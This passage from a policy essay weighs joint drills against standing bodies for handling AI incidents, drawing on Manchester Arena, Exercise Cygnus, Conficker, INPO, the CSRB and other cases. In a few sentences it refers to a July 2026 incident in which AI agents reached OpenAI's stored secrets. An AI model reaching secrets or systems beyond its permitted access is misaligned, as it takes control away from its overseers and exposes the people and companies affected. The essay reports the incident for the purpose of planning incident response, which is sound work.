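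JESIP showed signs of going the same way. In January 2015, the board of ministers overseeing it asked Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) to check whether the services had adopted it. HMIC's *Review published on how the police, fire and ambulance services work together* found some good examples, but also that practice varied widely across the country and that joint working had not become routine.

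In May 2016, a year before the bombing, Greater Manchester Police took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, which included a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The exercise overwhelmed the Force Duty Officer, the inspector who directs the first response from the control room. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that Saunders called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response. Ng's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (2021) reports that, six months before the bombing, inspectors independently warned an assistant chief constable that the force relied too heavily on this one officer. The force had held more than 100 relevant exercises in two years, so it did not lack practice in general.

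The bomb exploded on 22 May 2017 in the City Room, a foyer outside the arena's main doors. It killed 22 people and physically injured 237. The response began well. Armed police quickly established that there were no gunmen in the room and guarded its entrances. Many paramedics should then have been able to enter, but only three did, and only one of them during the first 44 minutes. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables.

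Firefighters had suitable stretchers and the training to help but did not arrive until two hours after the explosion, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. Most members of the other services did not notice they were missing. The Manchester Arena Inquiry took this as evidence that JESIP had not become second nature, since anyone used to working with firefighters would have asked where they were.

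People at the scene had information that could have brought help sooner. The police commander in the City Room thought it was safe enough for rescuers without protective equipment, and firearms officers and the only paramedic there agreed. Nobody from the emergency services asked for the commander's opinion, and commanders elsewhere had to judge the risk without it. Andrea Bradbury, a retired counter-terrorism officer injured in the blast, phoned an on-call officer in the neighbouring county three times to report that there had been a single explosion. She then went to the Manchester force's headquarters to tell them in person.

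Saunders concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved. The evidence was conclusive that the other 20 victims could not have survived.

The services had plans for such an attack, but the plans failed at several stages. Many of the non-specialists who responded knew little or nothing about them. Some plans were unclear, and responders misunderstood others or did not follow them. Senior commanders made the problem worse. Almost all of them told the inquiry that it was not their job to check whether their subordinates had done what they should. In at least two services, so much depended on one person that a single omission could go uncorrected.

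During the hearings Saunders suggested abandoning JESIP. The witnesses persuaded him that its principles were still the best way to get help to the injured, and he recommended more practice, with exercises that included ordinary ambulance crews and fire control room staff. He also asked the British Transport Police, who police the railways, to agree with local forces on who takes charge at shared locations, and to test those agreements in joint exercises.

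Besides exercises, he recommended that the Greater Manchester Resilience Forum, an existing partnership of local responders, oversee a joint review of the three services' plans at least every six months. The local fire service, GMFRS, has since reported that responders ran an exercise three times in seven months to test how they alert one another. It also seconded a senior officer to the Forum, where the partners set up a group to commission exercises and training.

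### Exercise Cygnus and the Covid-19 pandemic

From 18 to 20 October 2016, Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's readiness for an influenza pandemic. Many organisations would have had to act together on its findings, whereas Manchester's police could have acted alone on the findings of their own exercise. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part in Cygnus, from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, the health services and eight local resilience forums, among others.

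The exercise found a serious weakness. *Lloyd*, Peters's article for a local-government magazine, quotes the final report's conclusion that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. But this finding did not commit anyone to correcting the weakness. In July 2017, nine months after the exercise, a director of Public Health England wrote that the lessons were not necessarily the agency's corporate position and suggested that "the appropriate organisations" review them and assess whether to take any further action. That wording gives no organisation a task or a deadline, and an organisation could comply by reading the report and deciding to do nothing.

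Peters reports evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that the exercise's lessons were kept secret from local government. Councils in the eight participating forums may have known about the exercise, but those elsewhere would have struggled to correct a weakness that nobody had described to them.

The inquiry's chair published her findings on preparedness in July 2024 in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), the association of English health service trusts, she found that the authorities had not fully learned from past exercises and outbreaks, that their policy documents were outdated and too complicated, and that they had paid too little attention to systems for testing, contact tracing and isolation.

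Even if the government had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, large gaps might have remained. The exercise concerned influenza, so fixing the problems it revealed would not necessarily have produced a testing and tracing system for a coronavirus.

Cygnus is also evidence that permanent staff are not enough. Public Health England was a standing body with expert staff who could write down the lessons, but following them up required somebody with a duty to chase other organisations and enough authority to get an answer. Hallett called for both a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and a single independent statutory body responsible for preparedness across the whole system, according to REHIS, the Scottish institute for environmental health.

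### The Boston Marathon bombing

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Three people died and more than 260 needed hospital care, according to *Why was Boston Strong?*, a Harvard study of the response. All the patients that responders took from the scene to hospital survived. The Boston Public Health Commission's *2013 Boston Marathon ESF-8 Health & Medical Operations* attributes their survival to years of planning by many agencies, which had placed medical resources at the race in advance.

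Boston had rehearsed before the marathon bombing. Security Magazine's *How the Boston Marathon Bombing Changed the Game of Sports Security* describes Urban Shield, a 24-hour exercise in which responders from several agencies take turns at different incidents. William Evans, who later became the city's police commissioner, told the magazine that earlier training had helped immensely. The US Department of Homeland Security reports in its own review that participants credited grants, training and exercises for the coordinated response.

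These judgements come from people with an interest in the result. DHS had paid for some of the preparation, the commission was assessing its own planning, and police officers who have trained hard will naturally feel that the training was worthwhile. None of the reviews compares Boston with a city that had the same hospitals and ambulances but had not rehearsed. *The Boston Bombing Review* (Erich, 2015) notes that the official state report, *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2014), credits both quick-acting medical responders and a well-designed system for treating many patients fast. Exercises may have contributed to both, but so may good staffing and everyday experience.

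Comparing Boston with Manchester presents the same difficulty. Both cities had held large exercises before a bomb exploded at a crowded event, but Boston's agencies had medical help close by, while the Manchester Arena Inquiry found the arena's own medical provision inadequate. Manchester's commanders also had to consider whether gunmen were at large. The comparison therefore leaves unclear how much Boston's drills contributed to its better result. Boston's experience does support planning for events with a known date, because its agencies could decide in advance where to put people and equipment. An AI developer could do something similar before a risky test by putting responders on duty and warning the cloud provider.

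Boston had another advantage because the marathon takes place every year, which gave the agencies a deadline that no committee had to set. The Daily Free Press reports that the state's findings reached "key stakeholders" before the 2014 race, months before the public saw them. Even so, in a review written ten years after the bombing, Duggan, Petrozzelli and Slattery (2023) argue that responders have missed many opportunities to learn from it.

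### The Conficker Working Group

Of these cases, the Conficker outbreak was the closest to a shared AI incident. Conficker was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and infected millions of machines. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact a list of internet addresses from which the worm's unknown author could send it instructions.

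Rival security firms, Microsoft, academics and the companies that manage internet addresses formed an informal group to block those addresses. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government, tells the story through interviews with 15 members. The method had three steps:

1. Researchers took the worm apart and worked out how it generated its list, which at first contained 250 addresses a day.
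2. They ran the same calculation for future dates, so they knew the addresses before the infected machines used them.
3. The *registries*, the organisations that manage endings such as .com and .info, registered or blocked each address before the author could claim it.

The group had no pre-agreed procedure and had never held a drill, but it could learn from an earlier failure. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. The firm held the addresses for about two weeks, but the criminals regained control when it could not afford to continue. For Conficker, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its registration fees, and most of the companies that register addresses also charged nothing.

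The group still took time to organise. Its mailing list began on 28 January 2009, almost ten weeks after the worm appeared and about a month after researchers had estimated that more than a million computers were infected. The core members met in early February at a conference in Atlanta that happened to be about threats to the same naming system. With a contact list, the group could have started sooner, and a short agreement on fees would have left it one less thing to negotiate.

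Conficker's author responded with a version of the worm that was harder to block. From 1 April 2009, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under 116 domain endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group trying to block the addresses had less than three weeks to enlist registries in more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them and had to use whatever contacts it could find. One registry thought ICANN was threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

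The group achieved this without an office or a budget, but it depended heavily on permanent organisations. The registries already had staff who could block addresses, and ICANN could waive fees. Conficker shows that existing bodies can work together without a new one above them, but it does not show that volunteers can manage alone.

Many members also had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker unpaid at night and at weekends. On 10 and 17 March they missed two addresses that should have been registered, and more machines updated themselves to the harder version. The Rendon Group attributes the slips largely to human error and partly to structural causes. Tiredness may have contributed, but the study does not establish this. By late March, the main mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make major decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it.

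Members thought their greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the infected machines. But the harder version could also receive updates directly from other infected machines, which blocking addresses could not prevent. On 8 April the author used that route to install other malicious software. Nobody knows what the author originally intended, so nobody can say how much damage the group prevented.

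The group considered its biggest failure to be leaving so many computers infected. Millions still were when the study was written in 2010. The group set up a clean-up team only after the worst of the emergency had passed. Some members thought it should have worked from the start with internet service providers, which could reach the owners of infected machines. Others doubted that a complete clean-up was ever realistic. Blocking addresses followed a daily list and produced visible results, whereas cleaning computers required slow work with organisations that had less reason to help.

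Containment took nearly a year, and some registries eventually decided to stop blocking addresses, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010). The core members of the Conficker Working Group later recommended hiring two or three people to direct the volunteers and keep track of details and priorities, rotating responsibilities, and keeping proper records from the beginning. The group needed outside money to write down its lessons and had to look for it as the work was ending, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents.

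The Conficker Working Group could have hired two or three people as temporary staff. The case for keeping them on depends on whether another incident will follow. The group briefly discussed taking on other malicious software but decided to concentrate on Conficker. One member estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the participants would also be on the lists of people fighting other such threats. The relationships could therefore survive without a permanent office, but a new group would have to rebuild its records and divide up the work again.

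### Which failures a better drill could have prevented

The table lists four causes of failure separately, but several occurred together in these cases, so correcting one would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

| Cause | Example | What a better drill could do | What someone has to do between drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on duty did not know the procedure | Non-specialist responders in Manchester | Include ordinary shifts and control rooms | Train new staff and schedule repeats |
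| No incident lead | Commanders in Manchester did not meet; Conficker's volunteers had no formal way to decide | Practise appointing a lead and handing over | Keep the rule up to date |
| Nobody owned the findings | Winchester Accord and Cygnus | Test the old fault again | Assign corrections and press for their completion |
| Volunteers were exhausted | Conficker | Show how many people a long response needs | Arrange paid staff or relief |

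Drills have the clearest advantage over a standing body when people do not know the procedure. A permanent secretariat could not have accompanied every ambulance crew in Manchester, but the crews could have practised with police officers and firefighters. Similarly, if only an AI company's head of security and two lawyers have rehearsed, the night shift will depend on reaching one of them.

The evidence for appointing an incident lead is mixed. Manchester's responders had commanders within each service but never formed a joint command, and people suffered as a result. The Conficker group also lacked a single lead, yet it blocked tens of thousands of addresses a day. Its members later asked for a leadership team with a formal decision process, but they wanted to keep working by consensus. Time probably explains much of the difference. The Conficker volunteers had weeks to argue about a list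 they could all see, while Manchester's commanders had minutes and were working from different information.

AI incidents could resemble either case. In July 2026 the agents reached OpenAI's stored secrets too quickly for responders to reach consensus, but warnings to the owners of other affected services could have waited for some discussion. A drill should therefore test whether responders can quickly name a lead for containment, even if they prefer to settle less urgent questions together.

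The most serious problem for a policy that relies on drills is that nobody may be responsible for acting on the findings. Another exercise in Manchester might have overwhelmed the Force Duty Officer again and produced a second report with the same recommendation. To correct the fault, the force had to move some of the officer's tasks to other people. It could do this without a new institution because it already had a chain of command and the authority to change its own staffing. It might have been enough to give a named manager a deadline and have a superior follow up.

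Cygnus required more than that because no single manager was responsible for the health service, government departments and local councils. AI companies would face the same difficulty with faults that involve more than one company. If a drill showed that a cloud provider and a developer recorded server names in incompatible formats, each might reasonably expect the other to change. Someone would have to propose a common format, keep asking about it and tell both chief executives if nothing happened. This could be a part-time job at first, but it would have to continue after the drill ended.

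Public inquiries sometimes follow up on their recommendations for a while. Saunders marked some of his for monitoring and set a period in which he expected substantial progress. Hallett published an update in January 2025 after governments had responded to her report, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. Such pressure can help, but it begins only after a disaster and stops when the inquiry ends.

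Exhaustion depends mainly on how long an incident lasts. A drill may reveal that only two people at a company can trace an agent, but it doesn't provide anyone to relieve them. Mutual aid could do that for a week or so. If the work continues for months, as it did with Conficker, the organisations need to pay people to do it or let some of their staff drop other duties. This is a good reason to have paid staff, but they need to be permanent only if long incidents are likely to recur.

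### Whether bad drills count against good ones

Defenders of drills can blame these failures on poor exercises. Greater Manchester Police made a similar argument in its *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022). The force accepted that it had not acted on earlier exercises, and said that robustly designed ones should have caught the failings.

The reply is fair about the people whom the exercises left out. If ordinary ambulance crews and control-room staff had taken part more often, organisers could have discovered before the attack that these staff did not know the plans. The reply does not hold for the overloaded inspector, because the Winchester Accord exercise had already exposed that problem. A more realistic exercise might have made the warning harder to ignore, but inspectors had also given the force the same warning.

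Organisations may also call an exercise good because the response succeeded, or poor because it failed. Manchester could then never count as evidence against drills, while Boston would always count in their favour. Organisations can avoid this by deciding beforehand what a good drill requires. It should have timed records and assigned corrections, include the people who would be on duty in a real emergency, and retest previous faults.

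Organisations need records made during an emergency because later accounts can be wrong. During an earlier review of the Manchester response, the chief constable said the force could show that its duty inspector had told the other services about declaring Operation Plato, the plan for attacks by roaming terrorists. The Manchester Arena Inquiry established that the inspector had not told them. The chief constable was repeating what others had told him, and Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, found it hard to understand how they had got such a crucial fact wrong.

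The need for follow-up also weakens the argument for drills alone. Someone has to work on the corrections between drills, and rival companies have to agree on who does it and who pays. A standing body doesn't guarantee follow-up either, since Public Health England had permanent staff and the lessons of Exercise Cygnus were still not properly acted on.

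## What standing bodies have added in other industries

Between drills, a permanent organisation can do the kind of follow-up work that nobody did after Exercise Cygnus. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. FIRESCOPE, a partnership of Californian fire agencies, maintains the rules they follow when fighting large wildfires together. Cyber Mutual Assistance lets North American utilities borrow one another's security experts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) investigated major cyber incidents until January 2025.

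Of these, only INPO clearly has the staff, budget and mandate of a standing body. The others rely on people lent by member organisations or a government agency.

| Arrangement | Founding event | Staff and money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, 1979 | Several hundred employees; members pay dues | None in law, but an insurer and the regulator give its findings weight |
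| FIRESCOPE | Southern Californian fires of 1970 | Mostly staff of the member agencies, with administrative support from the state | None over its members, who agree on rules by consensus |
| Cyber Mutual Assistance | The GridEx exercise and an attack on Ukraine's grid, both in late 2015 | A coordinator at each member; recipients of help reimburse its cost | None; members may refuse to help |
| CSRB | The SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in 2020 | Part-time members; a government agency supplied support and money | Could not compel anyone to give evidence |

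### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had faced the same fault and made the same mistake, but they recovered in time. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A drill there would have helped only if the people designing the drill had known what happened in Ohio.

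US utilities founded INPO that December, largely to pass on such lessons and raise standards at the weaker plants. Its main programmes include regular evaluations at every plant, accreditation of training, and analysis of events, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Evaluation teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with the best practice they know.

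INPO also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for the institute, says it collects data on components, power output and unusual events. A plant can use the data to compare its own reactors, and its head office can compare the company with the whole industry. When INPO finds a large enough gap through a visit or the data, it records the gap as something the plant needs to improve. A drill tests how one shift performs on one day, so it would probably miss a pump that fails slightly more often each month.

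INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, so it relies partly on insurance for its influence. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of long shutdowns. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

The regulator's power matters too. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not changed enough. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the company's management to the directors, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. Criticism from other utilities, made through INPO, evidently had more effect after the regulator had shut the plant.

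The third reason is that every utility suffers when one has an accident. Three Mile Island hardened public opposition to nuclear power in general, and executives knew that another accident could do the same. INPO privately shares its ratings with the chief executives, which embarrasses those whose plants do badly.

AI developers also share a reputation, but they compete more directly than nuclear utilities did in 1979. Most utilities could often pass the cost of improvements on to their customers, and because they had regional monopolies, an engineer who inspected another company's reactor was rarely visiting a competitor. An AI developer would reveal much more by letting a rival's staff study its tests.

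American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000, though output is only a rough guide to safety. Sudden automatic shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO may well deserve some of the credit for these improvements, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident, operators gained experience with designs that had been new in the 1970s, and changes in electricity markets in the late 1990s gave owners stronger reasons to keep their plants running.

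INPO missed some serious problems. It and the NRC had both been inspecting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for two decades when workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Outsiders also have trouble judging the institute because much of what they can read about it comes from the industry. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a section that INPO wrote about the industry's safety work. The plant ratings are confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes but leaves the public unable to check the inspectors' results.

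### Common command rules for wildfires

Fires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings over 13 days in the autumn of 1970. Federal, state, county and city crews all fought them, but each agency had its own chain of command, radio frequencies and vocabulary. "Tanker" meant a water truck to one department and an aircraft to another.

Congress gave the US Forest Service money to design something better, and the service worked with the state and with local fire departments in the partnership that became FIRESCOPE. The partnership produced two sets of rules. The first, the Incident Command System, covers a single fire. It gives every responder a standard role and title and puts everyone under one commander, or under a joint command if several agencies share responsibility. The second covers several fires burning at once, when agency representatives have to decide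 together which fire gets the next available engine.

A drill can reveal that two crews use the same word for different things, but someone then has to choose one meaning, print it in the manual and persuade every department to retrain. FIRESCOPE's committees still do this work, and they revise the field guide as equipment and experience change. Similarly, in nuclear safety, Mengesha writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard classification of incidents so that responders don't have to argue over terms during a crisis.

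The programme has few staff for a task of this size, and chiefs and specialists from the member agencies do most of the work. Since 1989, state law has made California's emergency and forestry departments jointly responsible for running it. This arrangement resembles the small secretariat that AI companies might use to maintain a joint procedure. The committees write the rules by which the agencies choose who takes charge of a fire, but do not take charge themselves.

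Such rules may not work as well for people who seldom need them. Californian crews use the command system every summer, on small fires as well as large ones. The British emergency services also had a common doctrine, JESIP, but in Manchester many responders did not follow it. How often people practise may explain more of the difference than how well the rules are written or whether the committee is permanent.

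FIRESCOPE's rules have spread widely, but it is harder to see how much damage they have prevented. In 2004 the US government made a version of the command system part of its national standard for emergencies. Other agencies presumably found it useful, but many also had to adopt it to qualify for federal grants. California has since had fires far deadlier than those of 1970. Hotter, drier weather and more homes near forests probably account for much of that, so the death toll is weak evidence for or against the command rules.

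### A power-grid exercise that led to mutual aid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, runs the electricity industry's GridEx exercise every two years. The third exercise, in November 2015, lasted two days and involved more than 4,400 people from 364 organisations in the United States, Canada and Mexico, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Simulated attack on power grid highlights need for improved communications* (2016). Participants practised responding to combined cyber and physical attacks.

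NERC concluded that the exercise had broadly met its aims but that communication needed work. The weak points included the online portal of the industry's information-sharing centre (ISAC) and coordination with law enforcement. Although the ISAC already had permanent staff and a channel to its members, it took an exercise to show how that channel would perform in an emergency.

A month later, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. An industry presentation by Batz lists both the exercise and the attack as key events before the creation of Cyber Mutual Assistance, so the programme cannot be credited to the drill alone. The exercise may have shown utilities what they lacked, and the attack may have persuaded them that they needed it soon.

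The programme's confidentiality contract, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement*, is dated 15 June 2016, only seven months after the exercise. The council, a group of utility chief executives that works with the US government, could take up the problem without waiting for a new organisation to be founded. According to Batz, its usual method is to identify an issue, convene experts, develop a plan, carry it out and report back.

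The utilities could also build on their long-standing practice of lending one another repair crews after storms. Batz points out that cyberattacks are harder to handle than storms because they usually come without warning, have no clear beginning or end, and are not confined to one region. A utility in Ohio can safely send its crews to Florida after a hurricane, but during a cyberattack its own network could be the next target.

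The programme's terms allow for that worry. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, no member has to help. Joining is free, and a company that receives help reimburses the costs of the company that provided it. Each member signs the confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator with the skills and authority to represent it. Members can also train together at two meetings a year, which should help coordinators get to know the people they may have to call.

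Help may consist of staff, services or equipment, but the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program* describes it as advisory and short-term. The Conficker volunteers would have needed help for longer than that.

After ten years the programme still brings together investor-owned, community-owned and cooperative utilities as well as gas companies, according to the American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026). Its survival suggests that members find it worth the little it requires of them. To judge whether it works, one would want figures on how often members have asked for help, how long help took to arrive and how often others refused, but these do not seem to be public.

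### The board that lost its members

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, after Russian spies used SolarWinds software to enter government networks. The board began work in 2022. Its task was to review significant cyber incidents and recommend improvements to companies and the government, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Its members were officials and private experts who also had other jobs. CISA managed, supported and funded the board, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

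The board finished three reviews. The first concerned a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and the second concerned the hacker group Lapsus$. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, considers the third the most significant. He led the team that drafted the board's founding order and later sat on the board, so he knows it well but also has a stake in its reputation.

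The third review examined how Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from US government accounts hosted by Microsoft in 2023. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft also accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 recommendations made to it (Egan and Nie, 2026, *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*).

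A drill could not have produced that report, because the CSRB interviewed the people involved in a real incident and published its own judgement, not Microsoft's. By contrast, OpenAI chose which week in July METR and Redwood Research would examine. The CSRB still depended on Microsoft's cooperation because it had no power to demand documents or testimony.

In late 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers that had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, his administration dismissed the members of every advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security, including the CSRB. In a memo, the acting secretary gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", and members could apply to return, according to The Record's *Trump administration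 dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage, and a former member, Katie Moussouris, expected that any successors would probably have to start again, although the interview notes would remain. The dismissed member also said the board had needed a few years to settle how it conducted investigations, so the country lost people who had only recently learned how to do the job.

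In February 2025 a nominee for deputy secretary told senators that the department would re-form the board "at the right time". More than four months after the dismissals, four Democratic senators were still asking the department to do this, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Greene wrote in September 2025 that the administration had appointed nobody but had kept the order that created the board. *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (Thompson, 2026) still described the board as disbanded in April 2026, and said that Congress and the public knew little about how the hackers had got in. Thompson is a Democratic critic of the administration, but his account of the empty board matches Greene's. No other inquiry appears to have replaced the board's review.

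### Whether the bodies caused the improvements

Industries usually set up permanent bodies after disasters. INPO, FIRESCOPE and the CSRB all began this way, as did the company that oil producers created to contain leaking wells after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Mengesha notes that such events typically prompt institutions to develop. Disasters also bring new laws, larger budgets and anxious managers, any of which could improve safety without a new body.

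An industry's safety record is also likely to improve by chance after a serious accident. Suppose an industry has a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident every year and founds an inspection body just after one. Even if the inspectors have no effect, the chance of getting through the next five years without another accident is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. An accident-free start is therefore weak evidence that the body has achieved anything.

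The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is famous because it lasted and its industry improved. Standing bodies that closed after two years, or met regularly without changing anything, rarely attract much attention. A list of well-known examples will therefore make standing bodies look more effective than they usually are.

INPO's visits offer a better test of its effect than the industry's long-term trend, because INPO visits plants at different times. A researcher could compare recently visited plants with similar plants still awaiting a visit in the same year. New laws and higher electricity prices would affect both groups, so any difference between them would be more likely to come from the visits. The comparison would be misleading if INPO visited troubled plants sooner, since some of those would have recovered anyway. The researcher would also need the confidential ratings,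 or at least the dates of the visits.

The other approach is to trace each finding from the report to a change in what people do. Microsoft responded publicly to specific recommendations in the CSRB's review, but it had already announced a company-wide security programme in November 2023, some months before the report appeared. By then the board's inquiry was under way and the theft had embarrassed the company, so it is hard to separate the board's effect from the breach's. The report probably made it harder for Microsoft to let the programme lapse.

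The dismissals of 2025 allow a comparison in the other direction, because they ended the CSRB's work while the hacking continued. The CSRB published a detailed account of the Microsoft breach, but if Thompson is right, no equivalent exists for Salt Typhoon. This is fairly good evidence that the CSRB produced knowledge that nobody else supplied once it was gone. The effect on the safety of American networks is unknown, because nobody can observe the precautions that telephone companies would have taken after reading a report on Salt Typhoon.

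Evidence for drills has much the same weakness, as the praise for Boston's preparations shows. So neither side can prove its case by pointing to what happened after drills were held or a standing body was set up. The cases are better evidence of which jobs people did only because they had the time and the mandate, such as comparing equipment data across an industry or revising a common manual for fifty years.

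### What the bodies cost

The people who know an industry best usually work in it, and they may be reluctant to criticise it. INPO's board consists of utility executives. According to the NRC's description of the institute, the industry therefore also wants an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, most of them from outside nuclear generation. The council can broaden the discussion but only gives advice. CSRB members withdrew from cases that involved their own companies. Greene reports that this happened often and proposes letting the board add temporary voting members with the right expertise. An AI body would have even fewer people to choose from, because many specialists work for a handful of developers or have recently left one.

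Consensus takes time. About a decade passed between the fires of 1970 and the general use of FIRESCOPE's command system in southern California. A decade may be acceptable for rules that will last fifty years, but AI companies change their models and tools within months, so they could start with a short text that they expect to replace. The utilities similarly signed a confidentiality agreement in 2016 while they were still developing the rest of their programme. A year later, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *ESCC Initiatives* (2017) described a task force still working on it.

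A new body can also make an existing one less useful. During the response to Salt Typhoon, companies feared that CISA would pass whatever they told it to the CSRB, which CISA supported. Greene, then at CISA, spent much of his time assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that some companies were more willing to share embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA, whose only task was defence. He considers the board's close link to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, and recommends housing the board's staff elsewhere.

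His experience suggests that the people who help during an AI incident should not work for those who will later publish a report on it. Separate organisations would cost more and sometimes ask a company for the same log files twice. Greene would reduce the overlap by having reviewers wait until responders have contained an incident and skip any incident that others are already investigating well.

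Investigators also need work between investigations. Greene warns against choosing a minor incident just to look busy, but he concedes that few organisations can leave a skilled team idle for an unknown period. He points to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose staff investigate transport accidents and, between them, track whether others have carried out the board's recommendations, analyse trends and teach safety courses. Nobody was responsible for tracking recommendations after Cygnus, so a review body could also follow up the corrections from joint drills when it has no incident to investigate.

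Political support was the CSRB's weakest point. It rested on an executive order, had no budget of its own, and a new administration could dismiss all its members in a day. A firmer legal basis would have helped. Australia modelled its Cyber Incident Review Board on the CSRB, according to Egan and Nie, but created it by an act of parliament. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a bill introduced by US Senator Ed Markey in September 2026 would give a board on AI-driven cyberattacks subpoena power and members with five-year terms. Fixed terms make members harder to remove, although a president could still leave vacancies unfilled.

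Giving the work to an existing agency, as Truby and Easterly prefer, does not avoid the risk, because an agency may keep its legal duties and still have nobody available to respond at a weekend. Thompson says that CISA has lost about 1,000 employees, almost a third of its staff, and that the government has closed a long-standing council through which it met companies that run critical infrastructure.

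Members' dues protect INPO from changes of government, but they make it dependent on the companies it inspects. Utilities have kept paying for more than forty years, and an insurer and a regulator have given them strong reasons not to leave. Without similar pressure, an AI developer that disliked an inspection could cancel its membership.

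## How far comparisons with a single physical bottleneck hold for AI developers

The Mont Blanc tunnel fire of 1999 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 each had a single physical bottleneck. Responders knew in advance where it was, just as inspectors know where each American nuclear reactor is. Companies set up a permanent organisation after both disasters, but those organisations may be useful partly because they deal with a known physical site. The two cases may therefore be weaker arguments for an AI equivalent than they appear.

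### Two companies in one tunnel

The Mont Blanc tunnel runs 11.6 kilometres under the Alps between France and Italy. A 1953 treaty called for a single company to operate it, but legal difficulties prevented this. From its opening in 1965, a French company and an Italian company each ran half of it from separate control rooms.

On 24 March 1999 a lorry carrying margarine and flour caught fire and stopped near the middle of the Mont Blanc tunnel, and 39 people died. The French and Italian companies that ran the tunnel had shared safety instructions since 1985, according to the two governments' *Rapport commun des missions administratives d'enquête technique française et italienne* (1999). The first controller to detect a fire was supposed to take command. The French controller saw smoke on his screens at 10:53 and the Italian controller saw it a minute later. Neither controller took command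 of the whole tunnel, and neither did either company's operations director. The instructions did not explain how a controller in one control room could direct the other half of the tunnel.

The controllers reached each other easily by telephone at about 10:54, and both entrances were closed by 10:56. They would have done extremely well in a drill that measured only how quickly they made contact.

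The two controllers then ventilated the tunnel differently. Their instructions were to extract smoke at full power, which the French controller said he did. The Italian controller could see drivers turning round and people on the road, and he chose to blow in fresh air to save them. The extra air helped spread smoke through the full height of the tunnel, but the joint inquiry could not say whether following the instructions would have prevented the disaster.

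Better coordination between the fire services might not have saved the motorists either. Those in the vehicles probably suffocated within 10 to 15 minutes, and the first public fire engines entered 16 minutes after the alert. Poor coordination did delay the fight against the fire, which lasted 53 hours. The French and Italian firefighters never agreed on a strategy, partly because they had not trained together. The lack of an agreed strategy was one reason they were slow to move equipment to the Italian end, where they could approach the fire more safely.

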